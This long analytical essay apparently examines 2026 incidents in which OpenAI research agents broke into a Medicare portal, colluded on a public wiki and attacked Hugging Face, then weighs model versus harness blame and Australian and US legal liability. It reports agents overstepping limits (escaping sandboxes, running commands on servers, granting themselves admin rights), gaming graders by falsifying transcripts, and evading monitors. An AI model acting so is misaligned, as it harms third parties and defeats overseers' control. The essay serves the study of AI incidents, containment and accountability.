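A rogue agent acts against its developer's intent. A harness failure occurs when the developer doesn't limit what the agent can reach or doesn't watch what it does. Both can be present in the same run, because rogue conduct is a fault in the agent and a harness failure is a fault in the developer's work.

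A test setup can also fail with hardly any rogue conduct by the agent. OpenAI has described such a case at Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Irregular told an OpenAI model to attack a fictional target, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the target happened to share its name with a real website. The model followed the testers' instructions but broke into the real website, which it took for part of the test.

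An agent would have to break out of a well-built, closely watched environment for its conduct to be rogue without a harness failure. The July attack on Hugging Face came fairly close to that, although OpenAI's staff had missed several warnings.

By OpenAI's own account, the Medicare run fits both descriptions, a rogue agent and a careless test setup. The company expected the agent to use published statistics and admits that the model took actions it had not authorised. It also admits that the model lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the Hugging Face attack, likewise mentions both the "reduced safeguards" and the models' misaligned conduct.

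Many people also take "rogue" to mean that an agent has aims of its own. No public evidence suggests this in the Medicare run, where the model was apparently still looking for the spending figure when it went through the server's files. If Netragard meant to deny that the agent had its own aims, it was right, but the agent didn't need them to run commands on a government server.

The remaining disagreement is over whether fixing the test setup is enough. Those who emphasize the agent's role expect the problem to recur when a model is moved to another setup, and to grow as models improve, while those who emphasize the setup expect ordinary engineering to deal with it, by cutting the connection and monitoring the logs.

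### A harmless task and a refusal

The argument against the agent is that the idea of breaking in must have come from the model. Its task was a harmless question about the cost of skin medicines, which didn't call for an intrusion, and nobody is known to have suggested one. The agent then met clear blocks, and after failing at one website it turned to another and broke in there.

Mowshowitz (2026) made much the same argument about other OpenAI agents in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, more than two weeks before Albanese's announcement. The researchers Thomas Larsen, Sydney Von Arx and their colleagues had just published about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left for one another on the public internet. By their reconstruction, the agents were doing a timed exercise in looking things up on the web, and were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them. The agents got around that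 limit and shared answers on an obscure German wiki. Larsen described them as "hyper-focused on succeeding at their tasks" and willing to take extreme actions to do so.

Mowshowitz thought the wiki findings answered the objection that OpenAI's models had hacked because they were told to. The Hugging Face agents had been doing hacking exercises, whereas the wiki case involved the innocent task of looking things up. The Medicare breach supports the same point more strongly, because its agent was given an ordinary research question and went on to run commands on someone else's server.

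The premise that the agents met clear blocks has weaker support for Medicare than for the wiki. The wiki's administrator gave a very plain refusal by fighting an edit war with the agents, whose posts show that they had noticed the deletions. For the Medicare run, the only evidence is Albanese's unexplained phrase "repeated blocks".

The change of target proves little by itself, since any good researcher tries a second website when the first one fails. It counts against the agent only because, according to Information Age's timeline, the agent had already been trying to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

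Even if all the premises are true, they don't show how the same model would behave with different instructions or under supervision. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news site, made this point about the Hugging Face attack: "Change the tools, access, time or safeguards, and the system may behave very differently."

### An open connection and nobody watching

The case against OpenAI's setup is that the company gave an experimental model live internet access, left off the usual safeguards, trained it in ways that rewarded persistence, and had nobody watching it, which made an intrusion somewhere inevitable. Netragard blames the harness most directly. Sandle (2026), in *Australia’s Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents*, also treated the breach largely as a problem of governance and monitoring.

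The agent reached a real government server, so it evidently had a route to the live internet, but OpenAI has not said publicly what kind of connection it provided. The wiki agents, which ran in the same weeks, were supposed to have read-only access. If the Medicare agent had the same sort of tool, it got round a limit OpenAI had set, and the company's mistake was to rely on a weak limit. If the agent had an unrestricted connection, OpenAI had hardly set a limit at all.

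No one disputes that safeguards were missing. The agent's persistence is harder to establish, because the evidence for it comes from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of that attack to an internal research model "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". The Medicare model was also for internal use and not intended for release, but OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that the two are the same model.

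OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the wrong kind of persistence. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set one. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself administrator rights and used them to change the time. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

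This premise supports both sides. OpenAI is at fault because it chose the training, but training changes the model itself. If a developer carelessly rewards an agent for getting past obstacles, the resulting model acts against the developer's intent, and a better harness won't undo what it learned.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare run, and the wiki activity makes its monitoring look worse. In Mowshowitz's timeline, the agents' activity on the wiki peaked from 16 to 22 June, the week of the Medicare breach. Visits from OpenAI's network addresses appeared on 21 and 22 June, just before the activity died out. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported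 it.

If OpenAI's staff were looking at the wiki on 21 June, they were examining misbehaviour by web research agents three days after one had entered the Medicare portal. A search of that week's other runs might have revealed the breach in June. Von Arx doubted that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. That is speculative, but OpenAI's own record shows that it had many chances to act.

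### OpenAI's findings on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. The agents worked in a sandbox (an environment closed off from other systems) with no direct internet access. They got round their network limits and then Hugging Face's defences. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

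OpenAI's monitoring picked up warning signs several times, but the people who received the alarms did not grasp what they meant. On 26 May, the company reports, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online when they shouldn't have. On 27 June an alarm went off, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal software store, OpenAI took it offline and found that someone had gained administrator control of it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

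OpenAI studied the test runs and the earlier training of the models involved, using AI to search the written reasoning from millions of runs. It found that agents were most likely to stray when their task could not be done. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks in the test but 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

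(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work. The research model probed off-limits parts of its environment more often as one of its training runs went on.

These findings fit the Medicare run well, since the portal probably did not hold the figure the agent needed and its task may therefore also have been impossible. An agent can also turn to hacking when its impossible task doesn't involve any. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete, with links to files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break into an internal service to get online, but failed.

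The strongest evidence for blaming the harness comes from a test OpenAI built afterwards to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's public products, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on a set of runs from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

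### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI also let outside investigators into its offices for six days in all. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report.

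About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

This investigation is useful for the argument about rogue agents because it covers the agents' reasoning text. METR found that agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and that some raised ethical doubts, but that this very rarely changed what they did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. A few held back. One stayed out of the attack because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data.

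METR and OpenAI differ slightly on what the agents were after. OpenAI said they were looking for solutions to steal. METR thought they were more interested in how the test would be scored, because many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and wanted to make a false answer look genuine. The agents had worked out the answers within hours, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any that had cheated. They spent days trying to fool this grader, but OpenAI was not using one, so they could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

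METR estimated that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of them. That is a more troubling motive than wanting an answer, and nobody has reported anything like it from the Medicare run.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigation did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, which would help divide the blame between model and harness. It also left out the wiki, where activity had ended four days before the period began. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. One of them, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, still called the incident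 "a major warning shot".

The three incidents are similar enough to compare, but the evidence from one doesn't transfer neatly to another.

| | Public wiki, May–June | Medicare portal, 18 June | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Looking things up on the web | Finding a spending figure | Exploiting software flaws in a test |
| Internet access OpenAI intended | Reading only, by the researchers' reconstruction | Not public | None directly |
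| Signs that the agents had gone too far | An administrator deleted their posts | "Repeated blocks" of an unknown kind | The task's rules; agents wrote that they were out of scope |
| Cooperation between agents | Yes | None reported | Yes, on a large scale |
| Who made it public | Outside researchers | Albanese | Hugging Face |

The Hugging Face transcripts show that OpenAI's agents can identify a boundary and cross it anyway, but not that the Medicare agent did so. The Hugging Face agents had been assigned hacking tasks, and many had hundreds of other agents urging them on. As far as anyone knows, the Medicare agent had neither excuse, but its reasoning is not public and it may never have identified a boundary.

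### What would have stopped it

On the Medicare breach alone, OpenAI's test setup was careless, whatever the transcript might show about the agent. An agent with no route to the live internet could not have reached the portal, and a reviewer that checked each risky action would probably have caught an attempt to run commands on a government server. OpenAI could have put both safeguards in place in June, and it could have guessed that it needed them because it had known since May that agents were getting online without permission.

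It is much less clear that a better harness will be enough in future. The Hugging Face agents were not given direct internet access but managed to get it. How well a sandbox works depends on how capable the agent inside it is, so a developer that improves its models every few months steadily weakens its containment unless it improves that too.

The hundredfold reduction may be the best result and not the typical one, since OpenAI wrote only that the rate "can drop" by that much, and it called the experiments preliminary. Part of the improvement presumably came from the standing instructions, which encourage the model to stay within bounds but work only as long as the model follows them. The ExploitGym agents also had clear instructions to use one particular flaw and no other, and METR found that they took enormous effort to get around this. A developer that cuts the rate to a hundredth but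 runs a hundred times as many agents will have as many intrusions as before.

Some improvements in models can make the problem worse. A model that works longer without giving up is more useful, but OpenAI's figures suggest that it is also more likely to stray. A model that is better at finding flaws will succeed more often when it strays. Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, reported fears that agents could probe critical systems faster than governments can contain them. At the October hearing, a committee member asked Jason Kwon whether an OpenAI model could breach Australian water, gas or oil facilities. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), he replied, "We don't know," because it would depend on each provider's security. His answer was honest, but it did not address whether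 the model would restrain itself.

The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. If the two behaved differently, the reason probably lies in their training, which developers can change. METR attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and 5% to Sol. These shares don't show which model was more prone to join in, because the number of agents that OpenAI launched with each is not public. If only 5% of the agents launched ran on Sol, the two models were equally prone to do so.

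The agents in the transcripts usually understood what their developers wanted, so a cleverer model that understands this better may not behave better either.

### The pause and the technical changes

OpenAI halted development and testing of advanced models for two weeks in August because of the Hugging Face attack, according to OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI called this second pause after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause began days before Albanese spoke, so it does not appear to have been a response to the Medicare affair.

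OpenAI had announced in August that it was narrowing or removing outbound network access across its research systems. Less than a month later, a model got online again, which makes it harder to blame the harness alone. The work may have been unfinished, in which case this was another harness failure. Or the model may have found a gap in the new defences, in which case a developer that was trying hard to contain its models still couldn't fully do so. A pause makes sense either way, since it gives time to find out which happened.

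OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which implies that the connection was the cause. The change also shows how little OpenAI is willing to rely on its models' restraint. If it trusted them to stay off other people's servers, it could have left the connection open and improved the instructions. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment, which would be pointless if it expected the containment to hold without testing.

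But the ban can't extend to products, because customers want agents that use the web. A model trained entirely offline will eventually go online, and its behaviour there will depend on what it learned and on the product's harness. If the problem lies partly in the model, the ban only shifts it from training to deployment.

Faster halts help remedy the lack of supervision. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and Kwon told the committee that additional monitoring lets staff step in immediately and stop training if a model misuses the internet. But somebody must first give the order. In the plan it published in August, OpenAI aims to have its monitoring system notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. If both steps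 take the full time, the agent has another hour, and it could finish with a statistics portal well before then. The same response would have made a great difference at Hugging Face, where the attack went on for days. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains models. It plans to detect and discourage misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, add training material on unauthorised access and harm to third parties, and set thresholds at which staff must step in during a training run. These changes make sense only if the model was part of the cause. OpenAI's overall plan therefore doesn't favour either camp's explanation, and it would have been unwise for the company to choose one before it knew more.

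### The evidence that would settle it

The transcript of the Medicare run would help most, because it should contain the agent's instructions and perhaps its reasoning. If the agent wrote that the portal's files were off limits and carried on, the case against it would be about as strong as the one against the Hugging Face agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on what investigators need after an incident, points out that public AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually leave out an agent's chain of thought. OpenAI has already shared such material with METR, whose team read unredacted reasoning from more than a thousand runs.

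A transcript covers only one run, so investigators would also need to know how often similar behaviour occurs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and count them. METR also suggests ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour goes away.

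Break-in attempts should be measured per refusal rather than per run. Suppose that one run in a thousand meets a refusal, and that the agent tries to break in after one refusal in a thousand. That is one attempt per million runs, which sounds like a freak event, but a developer should expect it whenever it sends large numbers of agents to websites that are likely to refuse them. OpenAI has the records to work out both rates for its own agents.

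The most direct test would be to run the same model again in a stricter harness. OpenAI could rebuild the old portal, with its flaw, on a closed network and ask the model the question about skin medicines a few thousand times, changing one thing at a time. Most of the blame would belong to the June setup if the model stayed out of the server's files when instructed to use public pages only, and to the model if it still went in. Running one of OpenAI's released models in the June harness would show whether the problem was specific to an experimental model.

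Such a test should count attempted intrusions as well as successful ones, because otherwise a harness that blocks every attack would make a badly behaved model look safe. OpenAI did something similar after an earlier case. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company replayed tasks in which a model had misbehaved, and that its new controls caught far more of the misaligned actions. That is good evidence about the controls, but it doesn't show that the model had stopped attempting such actions.

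## Whether OpenAI could be held legally liable

OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny relayed in November. The government has not explained why. A likely reason is that, although the agent's actions fit Australia's computer offences fairly well, those offences require a state of mind that nobody at OpenAI is known to have had.

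### Access, restriction and authority

The federal Criminal Code sets out its main computer offences in Divisions 477 and 478. The closest fit is section 478.1, which makes it a crime to cause unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. A prosecutor would have to prove that the data was restricted and that a person caused the access without being entitled to, intended to cause it, and knew it was unauthorised.

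The access itself would be easy to prove. Under the Code, a person accesses data by getting a computer to display, copy or output it. The agent read program files and settings, and it modified data when it created its test file, because the Code counts an addition as a modification. A person "causes" access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, even if they did not enter the commands themselves, so a prosecutor could start with the employee who launched the run and treat the model as that employee's tool.

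It is more doubtful that the data was restricted. The Code counts data as restricted only if an "access control system" protects it, and doesn't define that phrase. The portal's ordinary tables don't qualify, because anyone can get them. A prosecutor could argue that the source code and settings do, because the server's software controlled access by confining the public to the reporting form. The defence could reply that the portal signed in every visitor as a guest, and that a form without a working safeguard restricted nothing. Courts read criminal offences narrowly and might accept that reply, though the access would still be a hack in the everyday sense. The Victorian case could be stronger on this element because the reporting system there used an access key, unless the agency meant the public to have it.

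Lack of authority is the easiest element to prove after the access itself. Services Australia had invited the public to request tables, not to run commands on its server, and OpenAI has admitted that the agency did not authorise what the model did.

The offences in Division 477 are more serious but fit the facts less well. Section 477.1 requires an intention to commit a further serious crime, which nobody alleges. Section 477.2 carries up to ten years in prison for someone who modifies data knowing the change is unauthorised and is reckless about whether it impairs the data or its security. The test file was a modification, but it is hard to see what a small file impaired. Section 477.3 covers disrupting communications to or from a computer. The portal went offline in September, but probably because its owner was repairing it.

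A conviction under section 478.1 would also have cost OpenAI very little. Where an offence specifies only a prison term, federal sentencing law converts each month into five penalty units and lets a court fine a company five times as much as an individual. At the June 2026 value of a penalty unit, the maximum for one offence was:

24 months × 5 units × 5 × A$330 = A$198,000

OpenAI was later spending more than that each day on searching its old records.

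### Nobody who knew

A prosecution would probably fail on intention and knowledge. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. They know that access is unauthorised only if they are aware that it is. As far as anyone has disclosed, no one at OpenAI knew on 18 June that the agent was in the portal.

The model's own reasoning would not establish intent or knowledge in law, even if the log showed that it had recognised the files as off limits. "An AI agent has no legal personality", the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), so it can't legally hold either. A prosecutor has to show that the person or company that deployed it had the guilty mind. Hattie thought this would be "very difficult" where an agent does something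 its operator neither directed nor foresaw. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore had reached much the same view after the July attack on Hugging Face, before the Medicare breach became public.

Under section 478.1, a developer that monitors its agents closely takes on more criminal risk than one that doesn't, even though a safety law should encourage monitoring. If an OpenAI engineer had watched the agent enter the server and let it continue, a prosecutor could at least argue that the engineer knew. In this case, nobody knew because nobody was watching.

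Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge, but it does not satisfy either mental element of section 478.1. Under the Code, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and unjustifiably take it. If parliament amended the offence so that recklessness was enough, the prosecutor would have some evidence. OpenAI staff had noticed in May that agents were getting online when they shouldn't have. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) cites a New York Times report that employees had also warned, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, and that their warnings were ignored.

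Even then, the court would have to decide whether to measure the risk of a single run or of the whole programme, because the Code was not written for defendants who do the same thing billions of times. The risk in launching any single run is probably negligible, but over billions of runs an intrusion somewhere may be close to certain. The prosecution would therefore want the court to judge the whole programme, while the defence would want it to judge only the run in the charge.

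### How the Code finds fault in a company

A company has no mind either, so Part 2.5 of the Code sets out how to attribute a crime to it, with separate rules for the act and the state of mind.

A company is responsible for an act by its employee, agent or officer within the actual or apparent scope of that person's job or authority. In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, such as a broker or a sales representative. An AI agent doesn't fit this definition, because software is not a person and can't accept or refuse an appointment. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, makes the broader point that generative AI blurs the line between a tool and an independent actor, whereas criminal law assumes a human who can be responsible.

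Even if a court accepted the model as OpenAI's agent, the company would have a good answer, because it has said that the model took actions "we had not authorised it to take". That statement concedes fault to the public, but in court it would help to show that the model exceeded its authority. This rule also attributes only the act to the company, so the prosecutor would still have to prove a guilty mind. Arguing that the model is an agent therefore gains very little over treating it as a tool.

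Under the Code, a company has the required state of mind if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. One way to prove this is to show that the board, or a manager senior enough to represent company policy, authorised or permitted it. No public evidence suggests that either did. Where an offence requires knowledge, as section 478.1 does, showing that the board or a senior manager was reckless is not enough.

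The more promising route is corporate culture, which the Code defines as an attitude, policy, rule or practice in the company or in the relevant part of it. A prosecutor can attribute fault to a company whose culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law, or that failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance. OpenAI's research teams sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles, left safeguards off and, according to the New York Times, ignored warnings about monitoring. That conduct suggests a culture that led to the intrusion.

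But this provision was written for companies whose staff break the law because everyone around them does. Under it, a court starts from an offence that someone has committed and decides whether the company encouraged or tolerated it. No OpenAI employee is known to have had the required knowledge, and it is doubtful that a bad culture can substitute for a state of mind that no person held. Prosecutors have rarely used the provision, so there is little case law on the point. The evidence of such a culture is also weaker than it looks, since a team can be careless about containment without tolerating computer crime.

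### An intrusion from California

Being based overseas would not put OpenAI beyond the reach of the Code's computer offences, which cover conduct abroad if the result occurs wholly or partly in Australia. The portal belongs to an Australian agency, and if its server is in Australia, the access happened there. Prosecuting a foreign company for conduct wholly abroad requires the attorney-general's written consent, but the Code treats sending an electronic message into Australia as conduct that occurs partly in Australia.

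Evidence would be harder to get. Sparke Helmore warns that cross-border cases raise questions of jurisdiction and slow the collection of evidence. OpenAI holds the log, the prompt and the staff messages that would show what people knew, and Stone points out that this gives the company considerable power to obscure its own liability. OpenAI voluntarily offered Services Australia supporting evidence in September, but if it faced charges, its lawyers would probably decide what to hand over. A fine should be easier to collect, since OpenAI has business interests in Australia and about 75 staff there, according to a commercial directory Stone cites.

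### Privacy law and civil claims

Privacy law hardly applies to the breach. Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to take reasonable steps to protect the personal information they hold. At the portal that duty fell on Services Australia, and no one has found that the agent took any personal information. The Act's breach notification scheme also covers only personal information, so OpenAI did not violate it by staying silent for a month.

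Since June 2025, individuals have also been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy that was intentional or reckless. Nobody could sue on this ground over the portal breach, because the agent is not known to have read anyone's personal information. If an agent used the same method on a hospital's booking system, patients could have a claim without proving that OpenAI knew about the intrusion, but they would have to show what the company did and that it was reckless. Sparke Helmore thinks individuals could be unable to get this evidence, though a court can order a company to produce documents.

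Services Australia could consider a negligence claim to recover the cost of its response. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI fell short of what a reasonable developer would have done, and that this caused its loss. Its case looks fairly strong on the second point but is weaker on the duty of care, because Australian courts are cautious about awarding damages for purely financial loss, where no one is hurt and no property is damaged. Courts consider, among other things, whether the victim could have protected itself, and OpenAI would point out that the agency had left an old kind of flaw on a public website.

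The cost of the incident is also unknown. Stone asked what it had cost in staff time and outside help, and whether other work was delayed, but says "nobody could tell me". He argues that taxpayers may be paying for part of someone else's research. A court would need a figure, and the agency can't recover costs it never records, even from a company willing to pay.

A claim for breach of confidence might be more useful, even if it recovered little money. The portal's source code and settings are plausibly confidential, and OpenAI probably has copies in its logs. A court can order someone who obtained confidential material improperly to stop using it or hand it over. The agency would be better off asking OpenAI to do this without going to court, and OpenAI has little reason to refuse.

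### United States computer crime law

American prosecutors could in principle examine the same run under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. The Act can cover computers outside the United States, and it also lets victims sue. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) considers how the Act might apply to the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and says that a company that disables safeguards and connects a highly capable model to outside networks could plausibly be liable for recklessness.

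Their argument has a gap because recklessness satisfies only part of the provision they rely on, which punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional, which is also the obstacle in Australia. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

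Cohen and colleagues draw on two precedents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim to proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage. Both cases show that a defendant can be held responsible for unintended consequences. But Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche intended to send the update to its customers' cars, whereas OpenAI intended its agent to read public pages. The Medicare run is a weaker case for recklessness than the one Cohen and colleagues had in mind, because the Hugging Face models had been given a hacking assignment.

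American courts have also considered when a visitor to a public website lacks authorisation. PYMNTS, a payments news site, summarises the main cases. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, collecting public data from a site with no login did not break the law, but Power Ventures was liable to Facebook for getting around IP address blocks after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court asked whether a user had entered off-limits areas of a computer. The portal's tables resemble the data in *hiQ*, while its source code and settings look like an off-limits area. Unlike Facebook, however, Services Australia had sent no written demand to stop, and the "repeated blocks" Albanese described may have come from another website.

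An executive order of June 2026 directs the US attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It specifically mentions AI agents that take information later used for an unlawful purpose. No one suggests that OpenAI used the Medicare files for such a purpose. Ryan Calo, a law professor, doubted that a criminal case over the Hugging Face attack would succeed, because "the company or individual would have to be at least reckless", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). Above the Law, a legal news site, agreed that OpenAI had a very good defence, but found it unsatisfying that a hack should be acceptable if an AI carries it out.

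Services Australia could bring its own civil claim under the statute, which counts government bodies as possible victims. A claimant normally needs at least US$5,000 in losses, including the cost of investigating. The cost of penetration testers and overnight analysts would probably exceed that quickly. But the agency would first have to prove a violation, which requires proving intent.

### The outcome and the calls to prosecute

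In September, Albanese said, "There will obviously be legal consequences on it", Information Age reported. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that the government's inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

In its *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) asked whether "current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms" were sufficient. Officials could answer that question without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

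By 10 November Albanese was more guarded. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), he did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, or when asked whether the June incident would have breached his proposed laws. Answering yes to the first question would have admitted a gap in the law, and answering no would have led people to ask why nobody was in court, so his failure to answer directly is weak evidence either way. The government has kept the full review secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons.

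In September, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, called for a prosecution. He told Information Age that OpenAI's cyber security was "woeful" for a trillion-dollar company and that its officers "need to be held accountable". Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, feared that letting the hack go unchallenged would "set a poor social precedent". She thought it "a bit disingenuous" to call the models misaligned when they are built to overcome obstacles.

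Walsh and McKay had a reasonable complaint about OpenAI's conduct, but they work on computing, and the lawyer in the same article doubted that the offences applied. Woeful security is evidence of negligence, which section 478.1 does not punish. Training an agent to persist is also not enough to show that an employee knew it was inside a government server.

There are also reasons not to prosecute even if a case could be made. The known harm was small, the maximum fine was trivial, and a loss in court might have established that developers are not criminally responsible for their agents. OpenAI also reported the breach before anyone else had noticed it, and prosecuting a company that reports its own breach may make it slower to report the next one. That last argument is weaker because OpenAI did not report the breach promptly. The delay angered the government most, but it was not a computer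 offence.

### What recommendation 8 proposes

To address the gap in the criminal law, the rapid review recommended (recommendation 8) that the Attorney-General's Department work with the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs and others to consider two options, separately or together. One is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other, Bot Mutiny reports, is a failure-to-prevent offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in "harmful conduct" and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop the harm. The government has accepted the recommendation, which commits it only to considering the options.

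Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, explained the thinking by comparing the computer to a gun. He said nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison describes the problem with section 478.1 well, since not knowing is close to a complete defence. It also suggests a duty to check, because anyone handling a gun has to find out whether it is loaded.

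Criminal penalties for egregious non-compliance would work alongside the mandatory standards that the planned regulator is to enforce. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone intended an intrusion, only that the company had broken a safety rule seriously enough to warrant a criminal conviction. That should be easier to prove when a regulator has already warned the company in writing. No such rule existed in June 2026, so the penalties could have applied to the breach only if the standards had been introduced earlier.

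The other option resembles an existing offence in the Criminal Code. Under section 70.5A, in force since September 2024, a company commits an offence if an associate, such as an employee, contractor or subsidiary, bribes a foreign official for the company's profit. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the company knew about the bribe, but the company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent such bribes.

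| | Foreign bribery offence | AI offence in recommendation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | A company whose associate pays the bribe | A company responsible for developing the model |
| What must happen first | Bribery that is a crime, or would be one in Australia | "Harmful conduct" by the model |
| Who must benefit | The company | No condition proposed |
| Precautions | Adequate procedures, which the company must prove | Reasonable steps; who must prove them is undecided |
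| Maximum fine | A$33 million at the June 2026 rate, or more depending on the benefit or turnover | Undecided |

Parliament could not simply replace "bribery" with "hacking" in the existing offence, because that offence depends on another person having committed a crime, and a model can't commit one. Recommendation 8 avoids this problem by requiring only harmful conduct. But that phrase is vague, because a model can do harm in many ways, from deleting a file to giving bad medical advice. Parliament could narrow it by covering only conduct that would be a serious offence if a person did it deliberately.

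The proposal is also limited to the company that developed the model. A business that runs someone else's model in a carelessly designed harness would not be liable under it, even though that business may be the only one able to stop the model.

In *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), criminal lawyer Avinash Singh described the gap in the law as harm that AI causes "without human intent or negligence". An offence of failing to take reasonable steps would close a more important gap, because at present even a negligent developer commits no computer offence. It would not cover the harm Singh described, since a company that took every reasonable step would not be guilty.

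### The June breach under the new offence

An offence passed in 2027 would not normally apply to conduct in 2026, but the portal breach is a good test of the offence's wording.

The first condition would be easy to prove, since OpenAI developed the model. "Harmful conduct" would be harder. The offence is presumably meant to cover acts like running commands on a government server without permission, and the breach forced an agency to investigate. But Albanese called the direct implications minor, and the defence would cite that remark. If harm means damage or stolen secrets, OpenAI might be acquitted before the court considered its precautions. If harm includes the intrusion itself, the case depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable steps.

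Walsh proposes disconnecting the computer from the internet. This would certainly have worked, and OpenAI has since done it for frontier training. But it would have defeated much of the purpose of the exercise, so a court might not have considered it a reasonable step in June. A list of approved websites would have been less disruptive but probably useless, because any list for questions about Australian health spending would have included the Medicare statistics portal.

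More modest steps, all possible with existing technology, would have done better. OpenAI could have told the agent to use only published pages and to stop when a site refused it. Software between the agent and the internet could have held back requests that contained commands, and a second model could have reviewed risky actions before the agent took them. An alarm with a person ready to respond might not have kept the agent out, but it could have ended the access sooner. OpenAI could also have kept its ordinary safeguards on for this task.

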